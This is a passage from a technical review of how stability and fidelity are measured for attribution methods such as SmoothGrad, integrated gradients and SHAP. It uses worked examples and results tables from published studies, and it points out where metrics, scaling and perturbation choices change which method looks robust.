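The choice of δ matters more. Kiourti and colleagues use δ = 5 because they want a value large enough to cover all similar images that keep their class. In practice, this comes close to requiring only an unchanged label. In a two-class model whose other logit stays at zero, a fall in F_y from 6 to 1 reduces the predicted probability from 0.998 to 0.73. Confidence can also fall sharply without any change in F_y. If the logits go from (10, 0) to (10, 9.9), the probability falls from almost 1 to 0.52. Tolay's rule, which allows confidence to change by at most 0.05, is much stricter.

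To test whether a metric reflects the method or the network, they trained a good and a bad model on each of three datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy, good model | Accuracy, bad model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% |

OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for the good and the bad model, but max-sensitivity, computed from nearby training images, ranked them differently. On CIFAR-10, max-sensitivity put integrated gradients last for the good model and fourth for the bad one. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third place to last. SmoothGrad, which OSR ranked second for robustness, had the lowest fidelity, meaning that its attribution scores corresponded least well to the effect of removing features.

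Kiourti and colleagues see the constant ranking as evidence that OSR measures the attribution method. But the ranking could also be constant because OSR doesn't rescale the maps, so a method whose units give very small scores could appear robust for every model. Max-sensitivity has the same weakness, so units alone don't explain why only one of the rankings changed. Still, the experiment would be more convincing with scaled maps and more than two models per dataset.

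### Should the model's changes count?

Allowing for the model can give a good score to an explanation that is no use to its reader. Suppose two methods explain the same input under two perturbations:

| | Change in logit | Change in map, method A | Change in map, method B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First perturbation | 0.01 | 10% | 5% |
| Second perturbation | 2 | 10% | 60% |
| Largest change | | 10% | 60% |
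| ROS | | 10 | 5 |

Method B scores better on ROS because its large change coincides with a large change in the model. But a reader who compares the explanations before and after the second perturbation still sees the map change by 60%.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who learns that a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22 in a prediction of heart disease. The doctor will naturally assume that similar patients have similar values. In one of the paper's examples, a patient's nearest neighbours are almost the same age, but some have positive values and others have negative ones. Each value is correct, but the doctor can learn very little from a single one about how the model treats age.

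They also show that no adjustment to SHAP can solve this while the model itself is unstable. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so if the prediction changes by more than 0.26 within a region, at least one of 13 values must change by more than 0.02. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for gradients: if a model is known only to have bounded gradients, a gradient explanation is uninformative about its behaviour unless the explanation is also known to vary slowly nearby.

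These metrics are meant to judge the attribution method, not the model. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does, and that a method that hid this variation would hide a real fault in the model. On this view, a doctor who gets explanations that vary in this way needs a better model. This argument suits someone debugging the model better than someone who wants to understand heart disease, in line with the distinction Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola draw between uses of explanations.

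The reply is also overstated. For any single perturbed input, RRS and ROS divide every method's change by the same number, so they can't change how the methods rank. They can only weight some perturbations more than others, as in the table. This weighting is useful because a map that changes when the model hardly reacts is stronger evidence against the method, but the result still depends on the model.

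It may not be possible to completely separate the model's contribution to stability from the method's. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared three chest X-ray classifiers, all with an AUC above 99%. With the attribution method LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations. With Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3's stability score fell by 17.3% and DenseNet201 had the most stable explanations. If stability were simply the sum of a contribution from the method and one from the model, changing the method could not reorder the models.

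It therefore seems best to report changes in the map and in the model's output separately, and to combine them only when comparing methods on the same model. For readers of a single explanation, Günther and colleagues propose an "explanation card" that describes a region of similar cases and how much the SHAP values vary within it. A doctor could then see whether −0.22 is typical of patients around 43 or specific to this patient.

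## Stability against infidelity

A constant attribution map is perfectly stable whatever the model does, and a sharp change in a map may accurately reflect the model. A stability score therefore needs a second score that checks the map against the model, usually infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced together with max-sensitivity. Infidelity measures how badly the map predicts the effect of input changes on the model's output. Making an explanation more stable can raise or lower its infidelity, depending largely on which input changes the tester uses to measure it.

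### How infidelity works

Let I be a random vector of changes, one per feature. The tester subtracts I from the input, so the output drops by f(x) − f(x − I). The map's prediction of this drop is I·φ(x) = I₁φ₁ + … + I_dφ_d, which multiplies each score by the change in its feature and adds up the results. Infidelity is the expected squared gap between the two:

infidelity = E[ ( I·φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

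Suppose a map gives income a score of 0.2 and the tester lowers income by 3 units. The map predicts that the output will drop by 0.6. If the output drops by 0.5, this perturbation contributes a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01.

The perturbations used to measure infidelity have a different purpose from those in a stability test. They should change the input meaningfully, such as by blanking out part of a photograph, whereas those for max-sensitivity should be negligible.

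Infidelity is in squared units of the output, so a model whose logits are 10 times larger has 100 times the infidelity. A map of zeros is a useful reference point, and its infidelity is the mean squared change in the output. Yeh and colleagues multiply every map by its best-fitting factor before computing infidelity, so no map can do worse than zeros. But they don't report the value for zeros, so it is hard to tell whether an infidelity of 0.25 is good or bad.

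Finding the attribution map with the lowest infidelity is a linear regression problem. The changes in the features are the explanatory variables, the changes in the output are the response variable, and the attribution scores are the coefficients.

### The perturbations decide which map is faithful

If the tester removes features from the input (1, 1) by setting them to zero, the output of the earlier model f = x₁x₂ falls from 1 to 0 whether one feature is removed or both are. The table gives the infidelity of the integrated-gradients maps from the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 1), and of the gradient map.

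| What the tester removes | (½, ½) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both features | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One feature, chosen at random | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Feature 1, feature 2 or both, with equal probability | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The gradient is the worst of the three maps in the first row and the best in the second. The features are tested jointly in the first row and one at a time in the second, so neither row is the correct test in general.

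Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of perturbation:

| Perturbation | Map with the lowest infidelity |
| --- | --- |
| A tiny change to one feature | Gradient |
| One feature set to zero | The effect of removing each feature on its own |
| Random subsets set to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley values |
| The whole input replaced by a baseline | Any map whose scores add up to the change in output, such as integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP |

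In the last three rows, this holds after multiplying each score by the change in its feature. The last row is a very weak test, because even the map (3, −2) passes it perfectly for x₁x₂.

So the claim "SHAP is more faithful than the gradient" has no definite meaning unless the perturbations are specified. Yeh and colleagues also use this result to design two new methods. Noisy Baseline minimizes infidelity when a noisy version of a baseline image replaces the input, and Square minimizes it when square patches are removed. They chose squares because removing scattered pixels loses little information when the neighbouring pixels remain.

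### A case where stability costs fidelity

The function f(x) = x² has gradient 2x. Shrinking this gradient explanation to 2px, with p between 0 and 1, makes it more stable. At x = 1 with a perturbation budget of 0.1, its max-sensitivity is 0.2p.

For infidelity, let the test perturbation I be 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The output drops by 2I − I², and the map predicts a drop of 2pI. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the actual and predicted drops, which is (1 − p)² + 0.0625.

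| p | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the gradient) | 0.2 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3125 |
| 0 (always zero) | 0 | 1.0625 |

Every gain in stability reduces fidelity. An infidelity of 0.0625 remains at p = 1 because the function is curved. Its output rises by 1.25 in one direction and falls by 0.75 in the other, so no single slope fits both changes.

This trade-off disappears if the tester rescales the maps as Yeh and colleagues do, because all the maps with p above 0 then become identical. Other trade-offs can remain after rescaling. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 2), the gradient is (2, 1). If the tester changes one feature at a time by ±0.5, the gradient predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is 0. When scaled to unit length, the gradient has a max-sensitivity of about 0.06 for input perturbations with an l-infinity norm of at most 0.1. A map that always gives both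 features the same score has a max-sensitivity of 0, but its infidelity is 0.0625 even when scaled by the best-fitting factor.

Changing the model instead of the explanation can avoid the trade-off. The function ½x² + x has the same slope as x² at x = 1 but half the curvature. Its gradient has a max-sensitivity of 0.1, the same as in the middle row of the table, but an infidelity of only 0.016. Low curvature limits max-sensitivity, as described earlier, and it also limits infidelity, so Yeh and colleagues expect a smoother model to improve both.

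### A case where smoothing improves both

The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x) is a straight line with small ripples. Its gradient at x = 0 is 3, because the ripple is rising there. Averaging the gradient over one full ripple, from about −0.157 to 0.157, gives 1, the slope of the underlying line.

If the input can move by up to 0.1, the gradient can fall from 3 to 0.17, so its max-sensitivity is 2.83. The averaged gradient is 1 everywhere, so its max-sensitivity is 0. Test perturbations of ±0.5 change the output by 0.446. The gradient predicts a change of 1.5 and the averaged gradient predicts 0.5, so smoothing reduces infidelity from 1.11 to 0.003.

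That result depends on the size of the test perturbations:

| Test perturbation | Infidelity of the gradient | Infidelity of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ±0.5 | 1.11 | 0.003 |
| ±0.01 | 0.00000002 | 0.0004 |

The unsmoothed gradient is more faithful than the average for perturbations smaller than about 0.095, and less faithful for larger ones. It is therefore the better choice for predicting the effect of a tiny perturbation, even though it is unstable.

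*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise gives the same map, on average, as a simplified LIME that fits a linear model to Gaussian samples around the input. The regression that minimizes infidelity has the same solution if the test perturbations are Gaussian noise of the same size, so no explanation can have lower infidelity than SmoothGrad in that test. Smoothing with much less or much more noise than the test uses will therefore usually increase infidelity.

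### What the theorems guarantee

Yeh and colleagues prove three results about stability and infidelity. The first is that a smoothed map's max-sensitivity at x is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original map over the points used for smoothing. When the input moves, all these points move with it, so the smoothed map changes by the average of the original map's changes at those points, and changes in different directions partly cancel.

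The limit is an average over the neighbourhood, so smoothing can still make the explanation of a particular input less stable. The gradient of max(0, x) at x = 0.15 has a max-sensitivity of 0 for a budget of 0.1, because the gradient is 1 at every allowed input. If SmoothGrad averages over the range from −0.05 to 0.35, it includes some negative points, where the gradient is 0, so the smoothed gradient is 0.875. Moving the input to 0.05 lowers the smoothed gradient to 0.625, so smoothing raises the max-sensitivity from 0 to 0.25. The theorem applies to raw maps, not to maps scaled to unit length.

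The second result concerns infidelity:

infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original map nearby

C₁ is small if the test perturbations change the model's output at x and at nearby points by amounts that differ little compared with the nearby maps' errors in predicting the change at x. C₂ is the share of the maps' squared error that remains after averaging. It is never above 1, and it is small when some maps overestimate the change and others underestimate it.

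Both conditions hold for the line with ripples. At x = 0, C₁ is about 0.042 and C₂ about 0.006, and the average infidelity nearby is 0.57. The theorem therefore guarantees an infidelity of at most 0.006 for the smoothed map, and the actual value is 0.003.

The published condition, C₁ ≤ 1/√2, is too weak. At C₁ = 1/√2 the denominator is −0.68, which would make the limit negative, but infidelity can't be negative. The formula works only when C₁ is below ¼. To guarantee an improvement on the nearby average, C₂ must also be smaller than 1 − 2√C₁, which is 0.37 when C₁ is 0.1. The theorem can easily be repaired by applying the triangle inequality in the proof, which gives the factor C₂/(1 − √C₁)², valid for any C₁ below 1.

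The third result is that an explanation much more sensitive than the model must be unfaithful at some nearby input. Suppose that moving the input within the budget can change the map's predictions for the same test perturbations by up to A on average, and the model's reactions by at most B. If A is larger than B, the predictions can't be right at both ends of the move, and the infidelity must be at least ((A − B)/2)² at one of them. For the line with ripples, A is 1.42 and B is 0.27, so some input within 0.1 of zero has an infidelity of at least 0.33.

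This formula can fail unless A is larger than B, a requirement that Yeh and colleagues do not state. For f(x) = x with its exact gradient, A is 0 and B is 0.2, and the formula gives 0.01 although the infidelity is 0.

They also treat A as roughly equivalent to max-sensitivity, but a map can change without affecting infidelity under the test perturbations. For example, the earlier gradient map of max(x₁, x₂) flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the tester sets the whole input to zero, both versions predict the drop in the output exactly, so infidelity is 0 on both sides of the flip.

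For SmoothGrad, the amount of noise also limits instability. If the length of the model's gradient never exceeds M and the noise has standard deviation σ, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues state that the Lipschitz constant of the explanation is at most M/(2σ). The constant ½ is too small. For f(x) = |x|, M is 1, but the smoothed gradient has a slope of about 0.8/σ at zero. For Gaussian noise, the limit works out to about 0.8M/σ, which this example reaches. The paper's main conclusion, that doubling the noise halves the limit regardless of the number of features, still holds. With M = 1, σ = 0.2 and a budget of 0.1 in l2 distance, max-sensitivity is at most 0.4. This applies to the exact average, but a SmoothGrad map computed from a limited number of noisy copies also has sampling error.

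### The constant-explanation objection

Yeh and colleagues raise the constant map as an objection to lowering sensitivity, and note that some sensitivity is natural because the model is sensitive too. They therefore propose reducing sensitivity only as long as infidelity also falls. For x², this rules out the constant map, whose infidelity is 17 times the gradient's.

The reply works only if infidelity scores distinguish good maps from bad ones. When Saifullah and colleagues measured infidelity with noisy perturbations on their document models, they got nearly identical values for 11 of their 13 methods, all but the two based on attention weights. Infidelity was also uncorrelated with their other measures of faithfulness, and they judged it unsuitable for these experiments.

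The scale of the maps may be one reason. If a map's predictions are all close to zero, its infidelity is close to that of a map of zeros, whatever it highlights. Attention weights have different units from the other scores, which would explain why they stood out. If scale is the cause, multiplying each map by its best-fitting factor would help.

### Results on images

Yeh and colleagues tested their claims on 50 images per dataset. They measured max-sensitivity with an l-infinity budget of 0.1, after scaling the explanation maps to unit length. They measured infidelity with 1,000 perturbations, after multiplying the maps by best-fitting scaling factors. SmoothGrad averaged the explanations of 200 noisy copies of each image, with uniform noise of up to 0.2 per pixel.

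For the handwritten digits below, the test perturbation replaces the image with a noisy baseline. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it removes square patches, and the scores are multiplied by the input.

| Method | Digits: sensitivity | Digits: infidelity | CIFAR-10: sensitivity | CIFAR-10: infidelity | ImageNet: sensitivity | ImageNet: infidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.86 | 4.12 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
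| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 13.94 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 2.75 | 1.08 | 16.03 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.22 | 1.52 | 0.90 | 15.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.85 | 4.13 | 1.18 | 15.99 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 13.93 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | – | – | 0.93 | 5.78 | – | – |
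| Noisy Baseline | 0.35 | 0.51 | – | – | – | – |
| Square | – | – | 0.99 | 2.27 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

On the digits, smoothing clearly improves both scores. It cuts the gradient's sensitivity by almost three quarters and its infidelity by more than half.

The figures from Yeh and colleagues don't quite support their statement that SmoothGrad improves both scores for every method on every dataset. The gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 stays at 1.15, and the infidelity of guided backpropagation on ImageNet stays at 0.15. Several other improvements are tiny, such as the fall from 0.25 to 0.24. Because the tests used only 50 images and reported no error margins, the results on photographs mainly show that smoothing did no visible harm to fidelity.

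The most stable method is not the most faithful in any of the three settings. On ImageNet, Square has by far the lowest infidelity but also the highest sensitivity. Its low infidelity is expected because it minimizes exactly the quantity being tested. Its high sensitivity shows that a map can fit changes in the model's output well at each image and still vary a lot between nearly identical images.

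In a separate experiment on the digits, as SmoothGrad's noise radius increased from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity first fell and then gradually rose. This fits the earlier argument that the best amount of smoothing depends on the test perturbations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 2.0 also gives most of the noisy copies values that no real image has, so the average includes gradients that have little to do with the digit.

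Adversarial training also lowers infidelity, though not necessarily by improving the explanations. On the digits, every method's infidelity is between 5 and 9 times lower for the adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one. It falls from 2.42 to 0.36 for gradient times input, from 1.20 to 0.14 for SHAP, and from 0.46 to 0.06 for Square. If the network's output reacted 2.7 times less to the perturbations, every method's infidelity would fall by a factor of about 7 without any explanation getting better. Dividing by the infidelity of a map of zeros would separate this effect from an improvement in the explanations.

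A small user study suggests that large differences in infidelity matter to people. Sixteen participants saw images that paired a picture of a bird or a frog with a caption. One model relied only on the picture and another only on the caption, and participants had to identify the model from the attribution map.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
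| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map with the lowest infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Each percentage rests on 32 answers, and guessing would give 50%. SmoothGrad's lower infidelity therefore brought no detectable benefit here. The last map was very helpful, but the test perturbations removed the left or right half of the image, which closely matches the question participants had to answer.

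### Studies that find a cost

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that a robust model gives robust explanations without losing faithfulness. If the model is not robust, smoothing it makes its explanations strictly more robust but can make them less faithful. Tan and Tian prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four types of network.

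This doesn't contradict the theorems of Yeh and colleagues, which guarantee lower infidelity only under certain conditions. The line with ripples meets those conditions for perturbations of ±0.5 but not for ±0.01.

Other studies find that smoothing reduces fidelity partly because of how they define fidelity. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) defines the fidelity error of SmoothGrad as the distance between the smoothed map and the original gradient map. By this definition the original gradient has zero error, so smoothing can never improve fidelity. For the line with ripples, replacing the gradient of 3 with the smoothed value of 1 gives a fidelity error of 2, although it makes the predictions for ±0.5 far more accurate.

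Ye and Farnia prove that SmoothGrad's fidelity error is at most proportional to the noise level. The error can be zero, as it is for x², where averaging the gradient over symmetric noise doesn't change it. Their "stability" concerns retraining the network on different data, so it is a different property from the one in this section. When they trained networks on two separate halves of ImageNet, the SmoothGrad maps agreed much better than the plain gradient maps. They recommend favouring fidelity for debugging a model and stability for studying the underlying phenomenon, much as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do.

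*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of faithfulness in terms of a substitute model. A SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. Blurring the line with ripples gives the line without ripples, whose correct slope is 1. The explanation is therefore faithful to the blurred model, not to the model in use.

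They measure how far the substitute departs from the original by comparing the amount of fine detail in their gradient maps. This can show that smoothing has removed detail, but not whether the remaining highlights are on the right pixels. Like Tan and Tian, they propose smoothing the model instead of the explanation, in their case by training the network with a smoothed ReLU from the start. Across four image datasets, smoother units gave plain gradient maps with less fine detail, which left less for SmoothGrad to remove.

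Kiourti and colleagues compared different attribution methods instead of smoothing a single one. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were among the least robust methods in their tests but had higher fidelity than the more robust ones. They suggest that there may be a general trade-off between robustness and fidelity but do not claim to have established one. A comparison between methods is weaker evidence for such a trade-off than smoothing a single method, because the methods differ in many other ways.

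*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduces MeTFA, a procedure for stabilizing existing explanations. MeTFA's effect on measured faithfulness depends on the metric. It slightly lowers the scores of some methods on the usual faithfulness metrics, but significantly raises them on versions that take noise into account. A possible reason is that the original maps fit quirks of the exact input that disappear under slight noise.

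Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how each study tests fidelity. Smoothing lowers measured fidelity in studies that treat the unsmoothed gradient as the truth, but often raises it in studies that test larger changes.

### Combining attributions

Smoothing averages one method's attributions over many inputs, whereas Decker and colleagues average the attributions of several methods at the same input. They give each method a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, and choose the weights separately for every prediction.

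Combining maps from different methods can help because their errors partly cancel. Suppose removing a patch lowers the output by 1.0, and two maps predict drops of 1.4 and 0.6. Each has a squared error of 0.16, but their average predicts 1.0 and has no error. Decker and colleagues prove that, for a squared-error score such as infidelity, the combined map scores at least as well as the weighted average of the individual maps' scores. The gain increases as the maps disagree more.

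Infidelity and the squared version of average sensitivity are both quadratic functions of the weights. A standard solver can therefore find the best weights for either one, or for their sum. The solver could put all the weight on one method, so the combination it finds is never worse than the best individual method on the chosen score for the perturbations used in the optimization.

Decker and colleagues chose the weights with 50 perturbations per image and tested them with 200 new ones. The table shows results for seven gradient-based methods, using a ResNet18 network and 500 ImageNet photographs. The optimization for fidelity replaced pixels with blurred ones, whereas the infidelity values below come from replacing them with zeros, which makes the test harder.

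| Map | Average sensitivity | Infidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best individual method on each score | 0.483 | 3.14 |
| Simple average of all seven | 0.529 | 3.16 |
| Weights chosen for fidelity | 0.471 | 2.82 |
| Weights chosen for both | 0.427 | 2.83 |
| Weights chosen for stability | 0.410 | 2.97 |

All three optimized combinations beat every individual method on both average sensitivity and infidelity, including the combination whose weights were chosen only for stability. Among the combinations, there is a small trade-off between the two scores. Moving from the weights for both goals to the weights for stability lowers average sensitivity by 0.017 and raises infidelity by 0.14.

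The same weights balance the two goals differently depending on the model's units, because infidelity is in squared units of the output. If the logits were ten times larger, infidelity would dominate the sum.

In the same paper, the choice of perturbation seems to reverse the ranking of two attribution methods. On ResNet18, SmoothGrad has lower infidelity than integrated gradients when blurred pixels replace the originals (2.92 against 3.37), but higher infidelity when zeros replace them (3.61 against 3.14). This reversal is plausible because integrated gradients often uses a baseline of zeros.

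The accompanying correlations between predicted and actual changes suggest a simpler explanation:

| Method | Correlation, blurred pixels | Correlation, zeros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Gradient times input hardly changes, while the other two methods almost exactly exchange values. Two rows of the published results may have been swapped, so this reversal needs checking before anyone relies on it.

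The optimization for the combined maps treats the weights as fixed while the input changes, but a user who explains a slightly different photograph would get newly calculated weights. Decker and colleagues report that the weights vary greatly between photographs, for many methods over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. If the weights also change sharply between nearly identical photographs, users will see less stable explanations than scores calculated with fixed weights suggest. Recalculating the weights for every perturbed input would show whether this happens, but would require solving a new optimization each time.

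## How the choice of metric changes which method looks fragile

Published comparisons of attribution methods sometimes contradict each other, and readers often can't tell whether the cause is the methods, the models or the way each study measured stability.

### Two papers that disagree about SHAP

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods that only query the model, such as LIME and SHAP, are less stable than gradient-based ones. Yeh and colleagues found the opposite for SHAP on handwritten digits. SHAP's max-sensitivity was 0.35, compared with 0.47 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for gradient times input.

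The papers can only disagree about SHAP, because Yeh and colleagues didn't test LIME. Most of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's tests on tabular data used random forests, which have no useful gradients, so those tests covered only LIME and SHAP. Their main comparison with gradient methods uses 100 digit images, and there they name LIME, not SHAP, as the worst affected.

Both searched for perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, but almost everything else differed:

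| | Study that found SHAP less stable | Study that found SHAP more stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Largest ratio of map change to input change | Largest map change |
| Scaling of the maps | None described | Each map to unit length |
| Search | Bayesian optimization, 200 explanations (40 for LIME and SHAP) | 50 random draws |
| Images | 100 | 50 |
| Model | A convolutional network | A separately trained convolutional network |
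| SHAP code | The package by SHAP's authors | Their own version of the SHAP regression |

As noted earlier, the shorter search for SHAP can't explain its poor result. The other differences could all have contributed.

As with relative stability, dividing by the input distance can penalize methods that use random sampling. Suppose a gradient map moves 10 times as far as the input, while a SHAP map moves only twice as far but also shifts by up to 0.05 between runs because of its random samples.

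| Input change | Gradient: map change | SHAP: map change | Gradient: ratio | SHAP: ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | up to 0.25 | 10 | up to 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | up to 0.052 | 10 | up to 52 |

SHAP has the lower max-sensitivity but the higher local Lipschitz constant. Whether this happened on the digits depends on whether the search included inputs very close to the original and whether the code fixed the random seed.

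Scaling could have shifted the comparison in favor of either method. Without it, the result depends on the units and magnitudes of the raw gradient and SHAP scores.

Which method looks fragile also depends on the network. In the appendix to Yeh and colleagues' paper, SHAP is the least stable of three methods on an adversarially trained network, scoring 0.23 against 0.21 for gradient times input and 0.16 for integrated gradients, but it is the most stable of the three on the other network. The doubts about scaling in that appendix apply here as well.

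Because the two papers differ in all these respects at once, nobody can tell the causes apart using only the published results. An experiment that takes fairly little computation could separate them. A tester would explain the same perturbed digits with a fixed seed, then calculate both the distance and the ratio for both raw and unit-length maps. All four scores come from the same explanations, so only a second search method would need extra computation.

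### Different scores for the same maps

Kamath and colleagues applied several scores to the same attribution maps, so neither the model nor the perturbation can explain any disagreement between the scores. The table shows their results for integrated gradients when random noise moves every pixel up or down by a fixed amount.

| Images | Noise per pixel | Top-k overlap | Spearman | Kendall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
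| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Traffic signs | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Flower | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Integrated gradients looks more fragile on Fashion-MNIST than on handwritten digits when measured by top-k overlap, but less fragile when measured by either rank correlation. On both datasets, the overlap is computed on the top 100 of 784 pixels, so the overlap expected by chance is the same and doesn't explain the reversal.

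A likely reason is the black background of the digits. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero. Noise gives many of these pixels small nonzero scores, which scrambles the ranks of most pixels but may leave the strongest scores on the digit in place. Clothes fill more of the picture, so noise scrambles fewer ranks.

Whichever score is used, the table doesn't show which dataset has the most stable explanations, because the noise levels differed. The noise in the digit images was three times as large as that in the clothing images and about ten times as large as that in the traffic sign images.

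Kamath and colleagues also tried adding one fixed noise pattern to every image. On Fashion-MNIST, the fixed pattern looks slightly more harmful than fresh noise by top-k overlap (0.53 against 0.54) but less harmful by Spearman correlation (0.72 against 0.68). By all three scores, it looks more harmful on the digits and less harmful on the other two datasets.

They take this as a sign that a single random pattern can attack a whole dataset. But fixed and fresh noise must give the same result when averaged over many patterns, because each image receives a random pattern either way. The differences probably come from the particular pattern drawn or from something else that varied between the runs.

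For one digit image, LENS and top-k overlap give opposite rankings of which kind of noise changed the attribution map more. The overlap is 0.68 after fresh noise and 0.62 after the fixed pattern, while 1-LENS is 0.99 and 1.00. Kamath and colleagues judge the map produced with the fixed pattern to be visibly less like the original, which agrees with the overlap but not with LENS. However, the LENS difference is only one pixel out of 100.

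### Six methods on ImageNet

The same paper compares six attribution methods on about 500 ImageNet photographs with random noise, for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. GradientSHAP is a variant of SHAP that averages gradients between the image and random baselines. "Spread" means that the top pixels had to be a minimum distance apart.

| Method | Ordinary: overlap | Ordinary: 3-LENS | Ordinary: 3-LENS, spread | Adversarial: overlap | Adversarial: 3-LENS | Adversarial: 3-LENS, spread |
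| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gradient times input | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

On the ordinary network, overlap and LENS rank the six methods identically. Spreading the pixels out drops the gradient from first place to fourth. This is weak evidence against the gradient, because third and fourth place are only 0.009 apart and even random placement would score above 0.61.

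The choice of network has a larger effect. Adversarial training cuts the gradient's overlap by more than half and almost doubles DeepLIFT's. On the adversarially trained network, LRP ranks second by overlap but last by LENS.

The choice of score even changes whether adversarial training appears to help. Four of the six methods become less stable by overlap, but four become more stable by either version of LENS, because integrated gradients and GradientSHAP get worse on overlap and better on LENS. For integrated gradients, the overlap falls from 0.26 to 0.19 while 3-LENS rises from 0.71 to 0.73. This pattern could arise either from highlights that move by only a few pixels or from highlights that spread over more of the image and match by chance.

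The rows for gradient times input and GradientSHAP on the adversarially trained network need checking. They agree to within 0.0001 on all three scores, although the two methods differ clearly on the ordinary network. A smoother network would make the two methods more alike, but it should also bring integrated gradients closer to them than it does.

### Small distances, different top features

Distances and rankings can also diverge when the input doesn't change. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each test input, with the model fixed. SHAP fills in missing features from a sample of background data, and each run drew a new sample of 100 rows. In one example, the model refused a loan with high confidence. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account status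 and credit history in another.

Hwang and colleagues use random reference models to decide what counts as a large difference. For the l2 distance, they randomly spread a total importance of 0.4 over the features twice and calculate the typical distance between the two results. For rankings, they randomly disturb a shared order. The threshold is the lowest value over a range of model settings. The table gives the share of pairs of runs above each threshold for a neural network designed for tabular data.

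| Dataset | Above the l2 threshold | Above the top-3 threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 0% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 30% |
| Census income | 0% | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0% | 49% |

Part of the contrast comes from the thresholds. Suppose three of ten features hold 80% of the importance on average, and the parameter that controls how closely the random draws resemble each other is 10. The formula then gives a reference distance of 0.15. On Give Me Some Credit, SHAP values from a random background are on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those computed with all the training data. The parameter would have to be about 2,500 to bring the reference distance down to 0.01.

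The total of 0.4 is also the same for every input. If the absolute scores for an applicant add up to only 0.05, two explanations can be at most 0.1 apart, so even reversing every sign would not reach a threshold of 0.15. Scaling the maps to unit length would avoid this problem.

Checking whether the most important feature changes gives more convincing evidence because it needs no threshold. On Give Me Some Credit, that feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. With CTE, a method that picks a more representative background sample, it still differed in 32.0%. On German Credit and Diabetes, however, the same feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs, so much of the change there is among lower-ranked features.

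These figures measure sampling noise, not sensitivity to the input, but a stability test that draws a new background for each perturbed input would include the same turnover.

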